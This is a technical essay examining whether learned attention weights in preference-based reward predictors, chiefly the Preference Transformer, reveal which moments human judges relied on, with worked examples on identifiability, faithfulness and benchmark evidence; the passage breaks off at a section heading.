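# Do learned attention weights show which moments human judges relied on?

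## What it would mean for a weight to reveal a judge's reasons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a good formula for the reward, so preference-based reinforcement learning uses human choices instead. A person, here called the judge, watches two short recordings of the agent and says which is better. A model learns from many such choices to predict further ones.

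Some of these models also give every moment of a recording a weight, and researchers have interpreted peaks in the weights as the events the judge relied on. If this interpretation is right, the weights would be useful because they would supply part of the reason for a judgment, while the judge gives only a verdict. Whether it is right depends on what the weights are and what "the important moment" means.

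### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and answered that one was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Each clip is a segment, which is a run of time steps that each have a state of the simulated world and an action.

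In *Preference Transformer*, a preference predictor with attention weights, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used longer segments of 100 time steps, or three seconds, and judged them themselves, following written instructions. For a four-legged "ant" robot in a maze, the first priority was to reach the goal quickly without wandering or falling. A judge was to mark down a segment that ended with the robot fallen, even if it had got closer to the goal than the robot in the other segment.

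A preference predictor turns each segment into one number, its score, and turns two scores into a probability. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For segments A and B with scores S(A) and S(B):

P(judge prefers A) = exp(S(A)) / [exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))]

Dividing by exp(S(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B)))), the form the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the difference is 2 and the predicted chance that the judge picks A is 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 give the same chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

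Fitting the predictor means adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to the choices judges made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the judge picked A and 2.13 if the judge picked B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make some errors even when the comparison is lopsided. That assumption lowers the predicted probability of A from 88% to 84%.

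### What an attention weight is

The 2017 method computes the score by summing one predicted reward per time step, so every step counts equally. A predictor with attention takes a weighted average instead. Attention comes from machine translation, where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* to draw on different parts of a source sentence for each word of the translation.

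Carried over to a segment of H time steps, it works like this. The network computes a raw number e(t) for each step. A function called softmax turns the raw numbers into positive shares that sum to one:

w(t) = exp(e(t)) / [exp(e(1)) + … + exp(e(H))]

The score is then the average of the per-step rewards r(t) under those shares:

S = w(1)·r(1) + w(2)·r(2) + … + w(H)·r(H)

Suppose 99 of 100 steps have a raw number of 0 and one has a raw number of 3. That one step gets a weight of about 17%, and each of the others gets about 0.84%. On a plot, the step appears as a spike about twenty times the height of the others, even though together they hold 83% of the weight.

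Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the "importance" of the item it multiplies, a term still in use. In their model, that item is an internal summary of one position in the sentence, and they wrote that each summary "contains information about the whole input sequence", with a focus on the nearby words. So a weight on position 7 is not simply a weight on word 7. The same applies to recordings whenever the reward at step 80 comes from a network that has processed steps 1 to 80, as in Kim and colleagues' model.

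### Five things "the important moment" can mean

In the example used throughout, one segment shows a simulated four-legged robot walking towards a goal. It flips over at step 60 of 100 and lies on its back until the end. The judge prefers the other segment, in which a robot walks slowly but stays upright. The predictor's weight curve for the first segment peaks at step 60. Kim and colleagues show a similar spike at a flip. The natural conclusion is that the judge marked the robot down for flipping.

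"The important moment" of that segment could be any of these:

- the highest-weight step, where the curve peaks;
- the step the model depends on, whose alteration or removal changes the predictor's output most;
- the step the judge looked at;
- the step the judge names when someone asks for a reason;
- the decisive moment, which would have changed the judge's choice, or its probability, had it been different.

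In the simplest telling all five are step 60. They need not be.

A large weight on a reward near zero adds almost nothing to a segment's score. In an invented example, the flip at step 60 has the 17% weight from above, and the per-step reward is 1 before the flip, 0 at the flip and −1 afterwards. The score is 0.16. Dropping step 60 from the average and sharing its weight among the other 99 steps changes the score to 0.19. Against a rival segment with a score of 1, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the flipping robot moves from 30.1% to 30.8%.

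It is harder to tell what the model depends on, because that deletion changed only the final average. Deleting step 60 from the input may also change the rewards at all later steps, if the network computes each reward from everything before it. The output could then depend heavily on step 60 through later steps with tiny weights. It could equally depend on nothing from the flip itself. A robot on its back looks much the same at step 61 as at step 100, so a predictor could infer the posture from any late step, even if the judge reacted badly to the fall.

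A person can also look at something without using it. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites the similar, well-known finding that about half of people who count ball passes in a video miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

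How far this applies to judges depends on the event. Hults and colleagues use the term inattentional blindness only for failures to notice things the viewer has no reason to expect. A judge told to mark down falls is expecting them, so it would be odd for that judge to miss the flip. The judge is more likely to look at a leg passing through a wall without noticing it, because no instruction mentions that.

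If asked for a reason, this judge will probably say "it fell over", which the instructions supplied in advance as a reason. But if the rival robot had reached the goal by step 40, the judge might have preferred the rival whether or not the first robot fell, and would quite possibly still have mentioned the fall. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses stated reasons to train preference predictors, but acknowledges as a limitation that such reasons may be noisy in practice.

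Which moment is decisive also depends on the rival. The flip decides the choice if the rival plods along upright, but it may not if the rival is another robot that flips at step 20. In Kim and colleagues' formula, the weights depend on one segment alone, so the flipping robot's curve is the same against every rival and cannot track a decisive moment that changes between comparisons.

The phrase "had it been different" also needs some care. If we replace only the frame at step 60 and leave the robot on its back for the remaining 40 steps, the judge will still mark it down. If the robot instead walks on from step 60, the judge may well choose it. And if a stumble at step 52 caused the flip, preventing the stumble also changes the choice, though the judge may never have noticed it.

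### Two links

Reading the peak at step 60 as the judge's reason requires two inferences, each of which needs separate evidence. The first is that the predictor's output depends on step 60 because the weight peaks there. The second is that the judge's choice depended on step 60 because the predictor's output does.

The same gap exists in other fields. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from learning about the phenomenon it models, and criticize interpretability research for often conflating the two. In their example, a researcher predicts pupils' mathematics grades. A linear model using only the Portuguese grade has a coefficient of 0.77, meaning that a pupil one point better in Portuguese tends to be 0.77 points better in mathematics. A three-layer neural network using all the available information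 cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in it corresponds to any fact about pupils.

An attention weight is an intermediate quantity in a network of the second sort. It might correspond to something in the judge, but calling it an "importance weight" does not show that it does. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw a related distinction between explanations that describe a model and explanations that describe the data behind it. Even an explanation that is true to the data would not be enough to show which moments were decisive. A decisive moment is by definition a cause, and Freiesleben and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, inferences of this kind reveal only associations.

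The first link does fail in practice. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models that answer questions about images. In seven of them, a few image patches received a quarter to four fifths of the attention over the image, whatever the question. In four of those seven, at the layer where the effect was strongest, the patches received 29% to 77% of the attention over the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the magnitude of the attention step's output. When the researchers edited the model so that these patches stopped drawing attention, the attention map changed sharply, but accuracy moved by at most three percentage points. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the same mismatch, high attention on uninformative items, across many kinds of model.

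In the other three of the seven models, all from the Gemma-4 family, the image patches did carry information that the models used, and the edit could change the output considerably. A reader with only the attention maps could not have told the two groups apart. This is presumably why *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) uses attention maps for illustration and interventions to test what the model needs. None of these systems is a preference predictor, and in a small network with one layer of weights over 100 time steps, the weights may be a better guide to what the network uses, but this has to be checked for each model.

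The clearest failures of the second link come from experiments in which a known formula plays the judge, so we know exactly what the judge used. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes such an experiment with a robot that feeds a patient. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The predictor learned to favour a small signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a small distance between them. The two are nearly the same in those recordings, so the predictor still got 97.6% of held-out comparisons right. But a robot trained on its scores moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it, and succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true formula. Even a perfectly accurate account of this predictor would name a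 quantity that the judge never used.

Hwang and colleagues created this problem deliberately. Their labels always favoured the robot that handled the larger of two cubes, and in training for the picking task the larger cube was always red. A standard predictor chose correctly 98% of the time, but when they swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%. In a version with camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%. Relying on colour is not inevitable, since accuracy barely changed on a pushing task without images. But a comparison provides at most one bit of information, and size and colour fit every training label equally well. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal which one the predictor uses, because size and colour are also correlated in the held-out comparisons.

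These experiments concern features of a scene, but it is easy to construct a similar example for moments in time. Suppose that the robots in the training data flip only after getting stuck in a corner. A predictor can then get every choice right from the stall at step 45, while the judges react to the flip at step 60. The weights may peak at step 45 and the output may depend on that step, so that the first link holds, but the weight curve will still point to the wrong event. In another predictor, the output may depend on the flip just as the judge's choice does, through the low rewards that follow it, while the weights peak at a step where nothing happens.

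### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. A weight curve is faithful if its high weights fall on the steps that the output depends on, and plausible if they fall where a person watching the recording would expect them.

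Faithfulness therefore concerns only the first link, and even that is hard to establish. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating these tests as an open problem.

Plausibility establishes neither link, but it is unusually tempting to rely on in this setting. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that the implied user of an attention-based explanation is mostly a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than agreement with human intuition. They conclude that such a user should drop attention weights and measure the influence of the inputs directly, though they allow that weights might serve a user with a different goal. Someone who wants to learn about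 a judge has a different goal, and human intuition seems relevant to it. The person reading the curve has watched the same clip and would also have marked down the fall, so a high weight there is easy to accept as the judge's reason.

That agreement is evidence of what the reader finds striking. A reader would accept a peak at step 60 even if it came only from the jump in the robot's joint readings as it turned over. The same reader would take a peak at step 45, when the robot stalled in the corner, for a mistake, even though it might reflect the judge's reasons more faithfully.

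## Weight curves laid beside the recordings

The idea that attention weights reveal what judges reacted to began with the Preference Transformer, whose weight curve spikes when a robot flips over. Kim and colleagues supported it by plotting the weights of a recording beside its frames and finding that the peaks fell on events that looked important. How much such a match can show depends on how the model produces the curve and on who compared it with the frames.

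### From recording to weight curve

The Preference Transformer processes each segment separately, in two stages. It takes a 100-step segment as 200 vectors, one for the state and one for the action at each step. The first stage is a small transformer, a network that uses attention to mix information between positions. It is causal, so its summary x(t) of step t can draw only on steps 1 to t. The summary at step 60 can therefore draw on the steps leading up to the flip, but not on the 40 steps the robot then spends on its back.

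The second stage, the preference attention layer, derives three things from each summary: a reward r(t), which is a single number, and two vectors, a query q(t) and a key k(t). The inner product of q(i) and k(t) sets how strongly step i draws on step t. This layer has no causal restriction, so step 10 can draw on step 60. For each step i, a softmax turns the inner products into shares:

a(i,t) = exp(q(i)·k(t)) / [exp(q(i)·k(1)) + … + exp(q(i)·k(H))]

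Each step thus produces its own weighted average of all the rewards, and the score is the mean of these H averages. Collecting everything that multiplies r(t) gives the weight of step t:

w(t) = [a(1,t) + a(2,t) + … + a(H,t)] / H

With these weights, the score is the weighted sum of rewards given earlier. Each weight is an average of 100 softmax shares, and the curve shows only that average. Suppose the 40 steps after the flip each give step 60 a share of 30%, and the other 60 steps each give it 1%. Step 60's weight is then 12.6%, the same as if all 100 steps had given it a share of 12.6%.

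Nothing comes after the weighted sum in this design, so w(t)·r(t) is exactly what step t adds to the score. This favours the interpretation, because in many other networks further layers process the output of attention and can undo or reverse its emphasis. But these contributions apply only to the recording as it stands. Editing step 60 can change the later keys and rewards, and because the weights must sum to one, the weights of the first 59 steps can then change too.

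Training does not directly constrain the weights, because no label refers to a particular moment. Kim and colleagues treat the older equal-weight formula as the special case in which every weight is 1. Their learned weights sum to one, so a flat curve has a weight of 1/100 at every step, but making the rewards a hundred times larger gives the same predictions as the equal-weight formula. The model can therefore learn a flat curve. If it learns a spiky one, that is a result of training, though perhaps only one of many that fit the labels equally well.

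### Two segments and some videos

The paper prints reward and weight curves for two segments from the same large maze. In the successful one, the reward rises as the ant robot nears the goal, and the weight spikes where the robot turns right to reach it. In the failed one, the robot struggles to get out of a corner and then flips. The reward stays low and drops when the robot is on its back, and the weight spikes at the flip. The weight curve has a different shape from the reward curve.

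On their project page, Kim and colleagues show the weights in videos, where brighter colours around the edge of the frame mark higher weights. They describe the weights as "well-aligned with human intent" and conclude in the paper that the attention layer can "capture the events critical to the human decision".

That is a lot to conclude from two curves and some sample videos. The paper gives no rule for which events count as critical or how close a peak must be to one, so peaks could appear to match by chance. As an invented example, suppose a viewer considers four events in a 100-step segment critical and accepts any peak within five steps of one. Up to 44 of the 100 steps then count as hits, and two randomly placed peaks would both hit up to about 19% of the time. In the failed segment, a spike in the corner would have looked just as convincing as the one at the flip.

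The match is even less informative because the judges were told to mark down a fallen robot. Their instructions also covered a robot moving away from the goal, so they bear on the turn too. The instructions do support the link from model to judge, because a judge who followed them did react to falls. But anyone could have worked that out from the instructions without a weight curve. A peak on something the instructions leave out would be more interesting, if judges turned out to care about it. The rule about falls also concerns how the robot ends up, so a judge who applied it literally needed only the last frame, and the rule doesn't quite predict a spike at the flip itself.

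Kim and colleagues filled every human role themselves, supplying the preference labels, interpreting the curves and later judging the trained agents. They had a good reason to label the clips, since they wanted clean labels from people who know robots, and they left crowdsourced labels to future work. But the people who decided whether a peak fell on a critical event had already decided what was critical when they labelled the clips. Having an outsider mark the critical events before seeing any curve would have been a much better test.

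The labelling was also quick, with the 1,000 comparisons for each large maze taking one to two hours, or roughly four to seven seconds per comparison of two three-second clips. Judges working at this speed could plausibly have reacted to one or two conspicuous events, but it is about as plausible that they went by where and how the robot ended up.

Kim and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which video game players took longer and moved their eyes more in important states, but they did not record their own judges' gaze. They also cite Daniel Kahneman's work on the peak-end rule, by which people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. This makes uneven weights sensible to try, but it doesn't show that these particular weights are right.

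In the paper's human evaluation, the researchers, again acting as the evaluators, compared recordings of agents trained on different predictors' rewards, without knowing which was which. Across 40 trials against each alternative, they preferred the agents trained on the Preference Transformer's rewards. They did not rate the attention weights or identify the moments that decided their comparisons.

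### The same inspection in later predictors

*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the method with a model that splits each recording into a stream of states and a stream of actions. One set of causal attention layers works within each stream, and another works across the two. The model then outputs a reward for each step, and the score is the unweighted sum of these rewards.

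This model has no w(t). Zhao and colleagues write that the sum is still "inherently weighted" because attention shapes every reward. That is loosely true, but the attention they plot is a different quantity from Kim and colleagues' weight. If step 80 takes a large share of its information from step 53, we learn something about how the model built the reward at step 80, but not what share of the score belongs to step 53.

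They describe four segments. In a successful maze run, attention within the state stream rises at step 23, when the ant changes direction towards the goal, and at step 93, before the last corner. In a failed run, attention within the action stream jumps at step 53, when the ant flips, and stays high until step 84 while the ant struggles on the ground. When a robot arm closes a window, attention between the streams rises at step 28, as the arm starts reaching for the handle, and at step 83, as it begins to push. In a failed attempt at the same task, this attention rises over the first 32 steps, while the arm reaches for the handle, and rises further as it then swings about aimlessly.

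These descriptions are reasonable, and Zhao and colleagues repeat them as captions to the videos on their project page. But the model produces three kinds of attention curve, and the discussion uses whichever one has a peak in the right place. One explanation is that an ant on its back hardly changes position, so the flip should show up more in its actions than in its states. This would be more persuasive if someone had predicted it beforehand. In the failed window attempt, both reaching and swinging count as important, and together they take up the whole recording, so a peak at any point would have matched.

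Zhao and colleagues ran quantitative tests, but none examined the weights. They removed whole modules from the network and found that the resulting agents scored lower. They also compared the predictor's choices with human labels on 50 new pairs of recordings. This comparison checks which recording the model prefers, but doesn't show which moments it uses. The labels for the maze and for the hopping and walking robots came from Kim and colleagues, but Zhao and colleagues collected new ones for the robot arm. They used written criteria that again named the relevant failures in advance, such as a window not fully closed.

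*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this interpretation as a premise. It extends this architecture to judges who disagree, using four sub-networks that can each learn a different standard of judgment. All judges share the layers that work within each stream, on the grounds that these layers capture "whether key events or task completion are achieved", which should be similar for everyone. The paper cites Zhao and colleagues, whose evidence on this point is the four segments. The design may still be a good one, but it would work less well if judges differed in which events they reacted to.

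Yuan and colleagues at least used crowdsourced labels for the mazes and the locomotion tasks, so the researchers were not the judges. The labels came from *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback. *Uni-RLHF* also trained a weighted-sum transformer, similar to Kim and colleagues', on its crowdsourced comparisons. Such labels would make a fairer test of the weights, because the people interpreting the curves would not be checking them against their own verdicts.

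### Do better agents vindicate the weights?

Most of the numbers in these papers measure how well agents perform after training on the predictor's rewards. Kim and colleagues trained agents on twelve datasets, with eight runs for each. This table summarizes their averages. In the first two rows, 0 is a random agent's score and 100 is an expert's. The third row gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Equal weights, current step only | Equal weights, with memory | Preference Transformer |
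|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The attention weights can have contributed only indirectly to the large gain in the mazes, by influencing which rewards the predictor learned. To train an agent, Kim and colleagues feed the predictor the latest 100 steps and take only the reward r(t) for the current step, so the agent never receives the weights. They list using the weights in agent training as a future direction.

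Even that is uncertain, because the Preference Transformer differs from its rivals in several ways. The model in the third column of the table scores each step in isolation. The one in the fourth column has memory, but it is an LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary one step at a time. Kim and colleagues report no version of their own model with the weights held equal, which would isolate the effect of the weights. One of their demonstrations clearly needs memory. After 300 human comparisons, a one-legged robot learned to do double backflips with the Preference Transformer's reward, but failed to learn them with a reward based on the current step alone. A reward for a double flip has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned, which cannot be determined from a single step, but it does not obviously need uneven weights.

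Another of their experiments is more direct evidence against crediting the weights. Kim and colleagues also trained the predictors on labels from a script, which adds up the benchmark's own reward over each segment and picks the larger total. The script counts every step equally, so there is no uneven weighting to discover, and it takes no account of flips. The Preference Transformer still averaged 50 in the mazes, almost the same as its 49 with human labels, while its rivals averaged 26 and 39. Its scores on individual datasets varied much more between the two kinds of label. In the maze dataset that supplied the two curves, it scored 42 with human labels and 23 with scripted ones, and in another maze dataset scripted labels did better. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learns a better-shaped reward by using the history, which seems right and has nothing to do with a judge's decisive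 moments.

The paper includes no weight curves for the models trained on scripted labels, which would have been an easy and useful check. If those weights also spiked at a flip, the spike could not show that the judge disliked flips.

If good agents were evidence for the attention weights, bad agents should be evidence against them. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the Preference Transformer on eight robot-arm tasks with 100 labels each. It did worse than the equal-weight model of single steps on seven tasks, though the difference on one was negligible. On a sweeping task it never succeeded, while the simpler model succeeded 40% of the time. With 200 labels per task, it did worse on six. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model's complexity is the cause. They also call its attention weights "difficult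 to interpret" because training uses only labels on whole segments, but the curve they show in support plots the model's rewards, not its attention weights.

Zhao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their model, PrefMMT, uses a plain sum, and it beat the Preference Transformer on average in every group of tasks, including the mazes, where it scored 56 against 41. A model evidently doesn't need an explicit weight for each moment to perform well. On four of the twelve tasks, an older model trained a better agent than PrefMMT did, but PrefMMT matched human choices better on the 50 new pairs for those tasks. So a predictor can train better agents while agreeing less with the judges, and even one that matches their choices may not rely on the same moments.

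A good score may not even show that the reward is good. The agents in the table learn offline, only from a fixed set of recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in such datasets with zeros, with random numbers, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many datasets the agents still performed well, sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. The effect appeared with several learning algorithms, including the one Kim and colleagues used.

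Li and colleagues attribute this to the caution built into such algorithms. An offline algorithm avoids actions that might lead to situations missing from its recordings, because it has no data on what happens there. In many datasets, a recording stops when the robot falls or otherwise fails, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones. An agent that stays close to the recorded situations will therefore tend to stay upright, whatever the reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reports a similar result for a hopping robot that also appears in Kim and colleagues' experiments. In one dataset, an agent trained on the true reward collected 1,046 points, and one trained on the same reward at every step collected 1,127.

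Some of the scores are still meaningful, because a bad learned reward can do harm. In the same hopper dataset, Kim and colleagues' agents averaged only 12 with the equal-weight model of single steps, compared with 83 with the true reward. (They used a different learning algorithm from Shin and colleagues, and the scores behind the average of 12 varied widely between runs.) When Shin and colleagues gave uninformative rewards to an agent steering a ball through a maze, most of the benefit of the true reward disappeared. The Preference Transformer's gain in the ant mazes probably reflects a better reward, but it isn't evidence about the attention weights.

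### Useful weights that no judge supplied

In several methods, weights derived from something quite different from what the judge relied on also help a predictor learn. The fact that learned attention weights help is therefore weaker evidence that they show which moments the judge relied on.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, took their attention weights from a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the environment from what has happened so far. It is trained without preference labels. After it processes a segment, its attention gives each step a share α(t), according to how much the prediction draws on that step. The reward predictor learns from preference labels in the usual way, but Verma and Metcalf also push its reward for each step towards α(t)·G, where G is its current total reward for the segment.

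On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, agents trained this way had an average normalized success of 0.66 over the course of training, compared with 0.56 for the method Verma and Metcalf extended. They also ran a control that the Preference Transformer paper lacks, spreading G equally over all steps. The control did little better than the original method, so dividing G unevenly matters for training.

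But those shares seem unlikely to describe a judge, because the labels came from a script that totals a hand-written reward and gives every step equal weight. When Verma and Metcalf made the attention term strong enough to outweigh the preference labels, the predictor learned nothing useful. They acknowledge that their method assumes states important to the world model are also important to people, and they leave the comparison with what people focus on to future work.

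They also inspected the attention by eye, much as Kim and colleagues had done. When the character in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* jumps from a platform to a rope, the world model's attention peaks at the moment of launch, which a viewer could easily assume a judge would care about. Attention can therefore peak on events that look critical even in a model trained without human judgments, presumably because the events that determine what happens next are often the ones people find striking. This weakens the original evidence considerably, since the Preference Transformer's peaks on a turn and a flip might have the same origin.

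*AttnSR* (2026) applies the idea to language models that act in text-based environments, where the only reward is for the outcome of the whole task. It traces the agent's attention back from the final step to earlier ones and gives the steps it reaches a share of extra reward, positive or negative depending on the outcome. On 274 household tasks, success rose from 91.2% to 97.1%. A control that ignored attention and gave later steps larger shares reached 92.3%, but it also differed in other ways. Each method had only one training run. An online shopping benchmark showed no clear gain.

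The method corrects for recency by lowering the shares of steps close to the end, which attention tends to favour. The Preference Transformer has no such correction. Its preference attention layer can attend in both directions, so it need not have the same bias. But its late summaries contain the whole history and its early ones contain very little, which might draw weight towards the end whatever happens there. *AttnSR* also interprets attention more cautiously, as a heuristic for relevance and "not evidence of causal contribution".

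Gao and colleagues' weights do not involve attention at all. Their method needs one recording of an expert doing the task. For each step of a segment it finds the most similar step in the expert recording, measures the distance d(t) between them, and sets

w(t) = exp(−d(t)/τ) / [exp(−d(1)/τ) + … + exp(−d(H)/τ)]

The score is the weighted sum of rewards, as in the Preference Transformer. The constant τ controls how uneven the weights are, and Gao and colleagues got the best results at 0.7. As τ grows, the weights become equal, and agents trained with equal weights did clearly worse. With 200 labels from human annotators, agents trained with Gao and colleagues' method succeeded 56% of the time at closing a box and 70% at sweeping an object into place, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer.

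This formula would give a very different curve for the robot that flips at step 60. Suppose the upright steps lie at a distance of 0.5 from the expert's and the steps from the flip onwards at 2.5. With τ at 0.7, each upright step gets about 17 times the weight of each later one, and the last 41 steps together get less than 4% of the total. The Preference Transformer's curve peaks at the flip, while this one drops there and stays low. Agents trained with each kind of weight have performed well, so we can't tell from an agent's success which curve, if either, shows what the judge reacted to.

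## What preference labels can and cannot fix

The Preference Transformer learns its weights only from judges' choices. Every weight curve is compatible with those choices, as arithmetic on a four-step recording shows, so the learned curve need not measure anything about the choices.

### Choices fix differences between scores

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can fix it to one value. Even the scores are not identifiable on their own, because the training penalty depends only on score differences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that they become identifiable only if we add a constraint, such as requiring them to sum to zero, and a chain of comparisons connects all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong a preference is, applies the same point to models that score new items. Such a model can meaningfully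 compare only items that similar training comparisons connect. If judges compared maze clips only with maze clips and hopping clips only with hopping clips, the data could not determine whether a good hop beats a good maze run.

None of this constrains how a segment's score is split across its steps. Suppose a robot stumbles at step 3 of a four-step segment, and a predictor gives the segment a score of −1.1. The table shows this predictor and two others that make exactly the same predictions.

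| Predictor | Weights | Rewards | Weight × reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 1, 1, −2, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, −1.4, 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Flat weights | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, −4.4 | 0, 0, 0, −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Original with 2 added to every reward | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 3, 3, 0, 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.9 |

The flat predictor is possible whenever the reward at each step can depend on everything up to that step, as in Kim and colleagues' causal design. At the last step, such a model has received the whole segment, so it can compute the original score, use four times that score as the last reward, and set the other rewards to zero. This works for every segment, so every predicted choice stays the same, and more labels cannot distinguish the two predictors.

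Flat weights are not special either. Take any rule that gives a segment positive weights v(1), …, v(H) summing to one. Set every reward to zero except the last, and set the last to

r(H) = S / v(H)

where S is the original score. The weighted sum is S again. A curve that peaks at the first step of every recording therefore fits the judges' choices exactly as well as one that peaks at flips.

A reward of zero everywhere but the end may look contrived, but there are more natural alternatives. Suppose the predictor must also score the clip when it stops after one, two or three steps. If we rescale the original weights to sum to one each time, the scores are 1, 1, −1.33 and −1.1. Writing S(n) for the score after n steps, flat weights reproduce all four if the reward at step n is

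r(n) = n·S(n) − (n − 1)·S(n − 1)

which gives rewards of 1, 1, −6 and −0.4. The stumble is still easy to see, but it is in the rewards, and the weight curve is flat. So even if judges compared clips of every length, their choices would not settle the weights of a model with memory.

Plotting the products w(t)·r(t) would show exactly what each step adds to the score, but preference labels don't determine these products. Because the weights sum to one, adding 2 to every reward raises every segment's score by 2 and leaves the differences between scores the same. Yet step 3, with 70% of the weight, goes from dominating the score to contributing nothing. In Kim and colleagues' model, changing a single number produces this shift if the linear map that produces the rewards includes a constant term.

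Subtracting the segment's score S from each reward would remove this ambiguity, because w(t)·(r(t) − S) is 0.21, 0.21, −0.63 and 0.21 both before and after the shift. But for the flat predictor it is 0.275 at the first three steps and −0.825 at the last, so this still doesn't settle the choice between steps 3 and 4.

### When the rewards stay fixed

Most of these alternatives change the rewards. A narrower question is whether a trained model's rewards and output together determine its weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) answered the equivalent question for language models. In these models, attention takes a weighted average of lists of numbers called values, with one list per word. Each number in the output gives one equation for the weights, and the requirement that the weights sum to one gives another. When there are more words than equations,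 different weights produce the same output. In BERT, which the paper studied, each list has 64 numbers, so the problem starts with texts slightly longer than 64 words.

In the Preference Transformer, the value is the reward, a single number. A 100-step segment has 100 weights constrained by only two equations, so the weights can change in 98 independent directions without affecting the score.

In the example of the robot that flips at step 60, the peak in the weights can be removed without changing any reward or the score. The rewards were 1 before the flip, 0 at it and −1 afterwards, and the score was 0.16. Suppose the weight of step 60 is cut from 17% to 1%, with half of the freed weight going to the earlier steps and half to the later ones. Every step then has a weight of about 1%, and the score is still 0.16. A peak cannot always be removed this way. In the four-step example, with rewards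 of 1, 1, −2 and 1, only a weight of 0.7 on step 3 gives a score of −1.1.

Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this removed a large peak on a separator symbol in the middle layers. It would not fix the Preference Transformer's attention curve, because each value in that model is a single number, so the subtraction would leave only the reward curve multiplied by a constant.

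Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that this proof allows any positive weights, whereas a real network has to produce them from queries and keys. Short keys limit the patterns of weights a network can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, though still not unique in general. They propose using shorter keys or longer values, and these changes did not reduce performance on ten text-classification datasets. The Preference Transformer could use only the shorter keys, because its value has to be a single reward, but Kim and colleagues gave its keys the full dimension of the network's summaries.

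### A weight on a step is a weight on a summary

Even if the weights were unique, each would apply to a summary of the recording up to that step, not to the event at that step. In the flat predictor, the summary at step 4 contains the information about the stumble, and nothing in the weight curve identifies step 3.

Brunner and colleagues measured this kind of mixing in BERT by calculating how strongly each internal summary responds to small changes in each input word. After the first of twelve layers, the word at a summary's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response. The median fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word had more influence than the summary's own word in 30% of cases.

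Their other results support the usual interpretation more. A simple linear map could recover the original word from 93% of the summaries in BERT's last layer, and most of the added context came from nearby words. If recordings behave like sentences, a peak at step 60 is probably related to steps around 60. But BERT learned by filling in missing words, which encourages it to keep track of the word at each position. Preference training doesn't encourage this, because it doesn't penalize a predictor for carrying all its evidence to the last step. The Preference Transformer is also a smaller network and its summaries exclude later steps, so BERT's percentages are only a rough guide.

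### What training may favour

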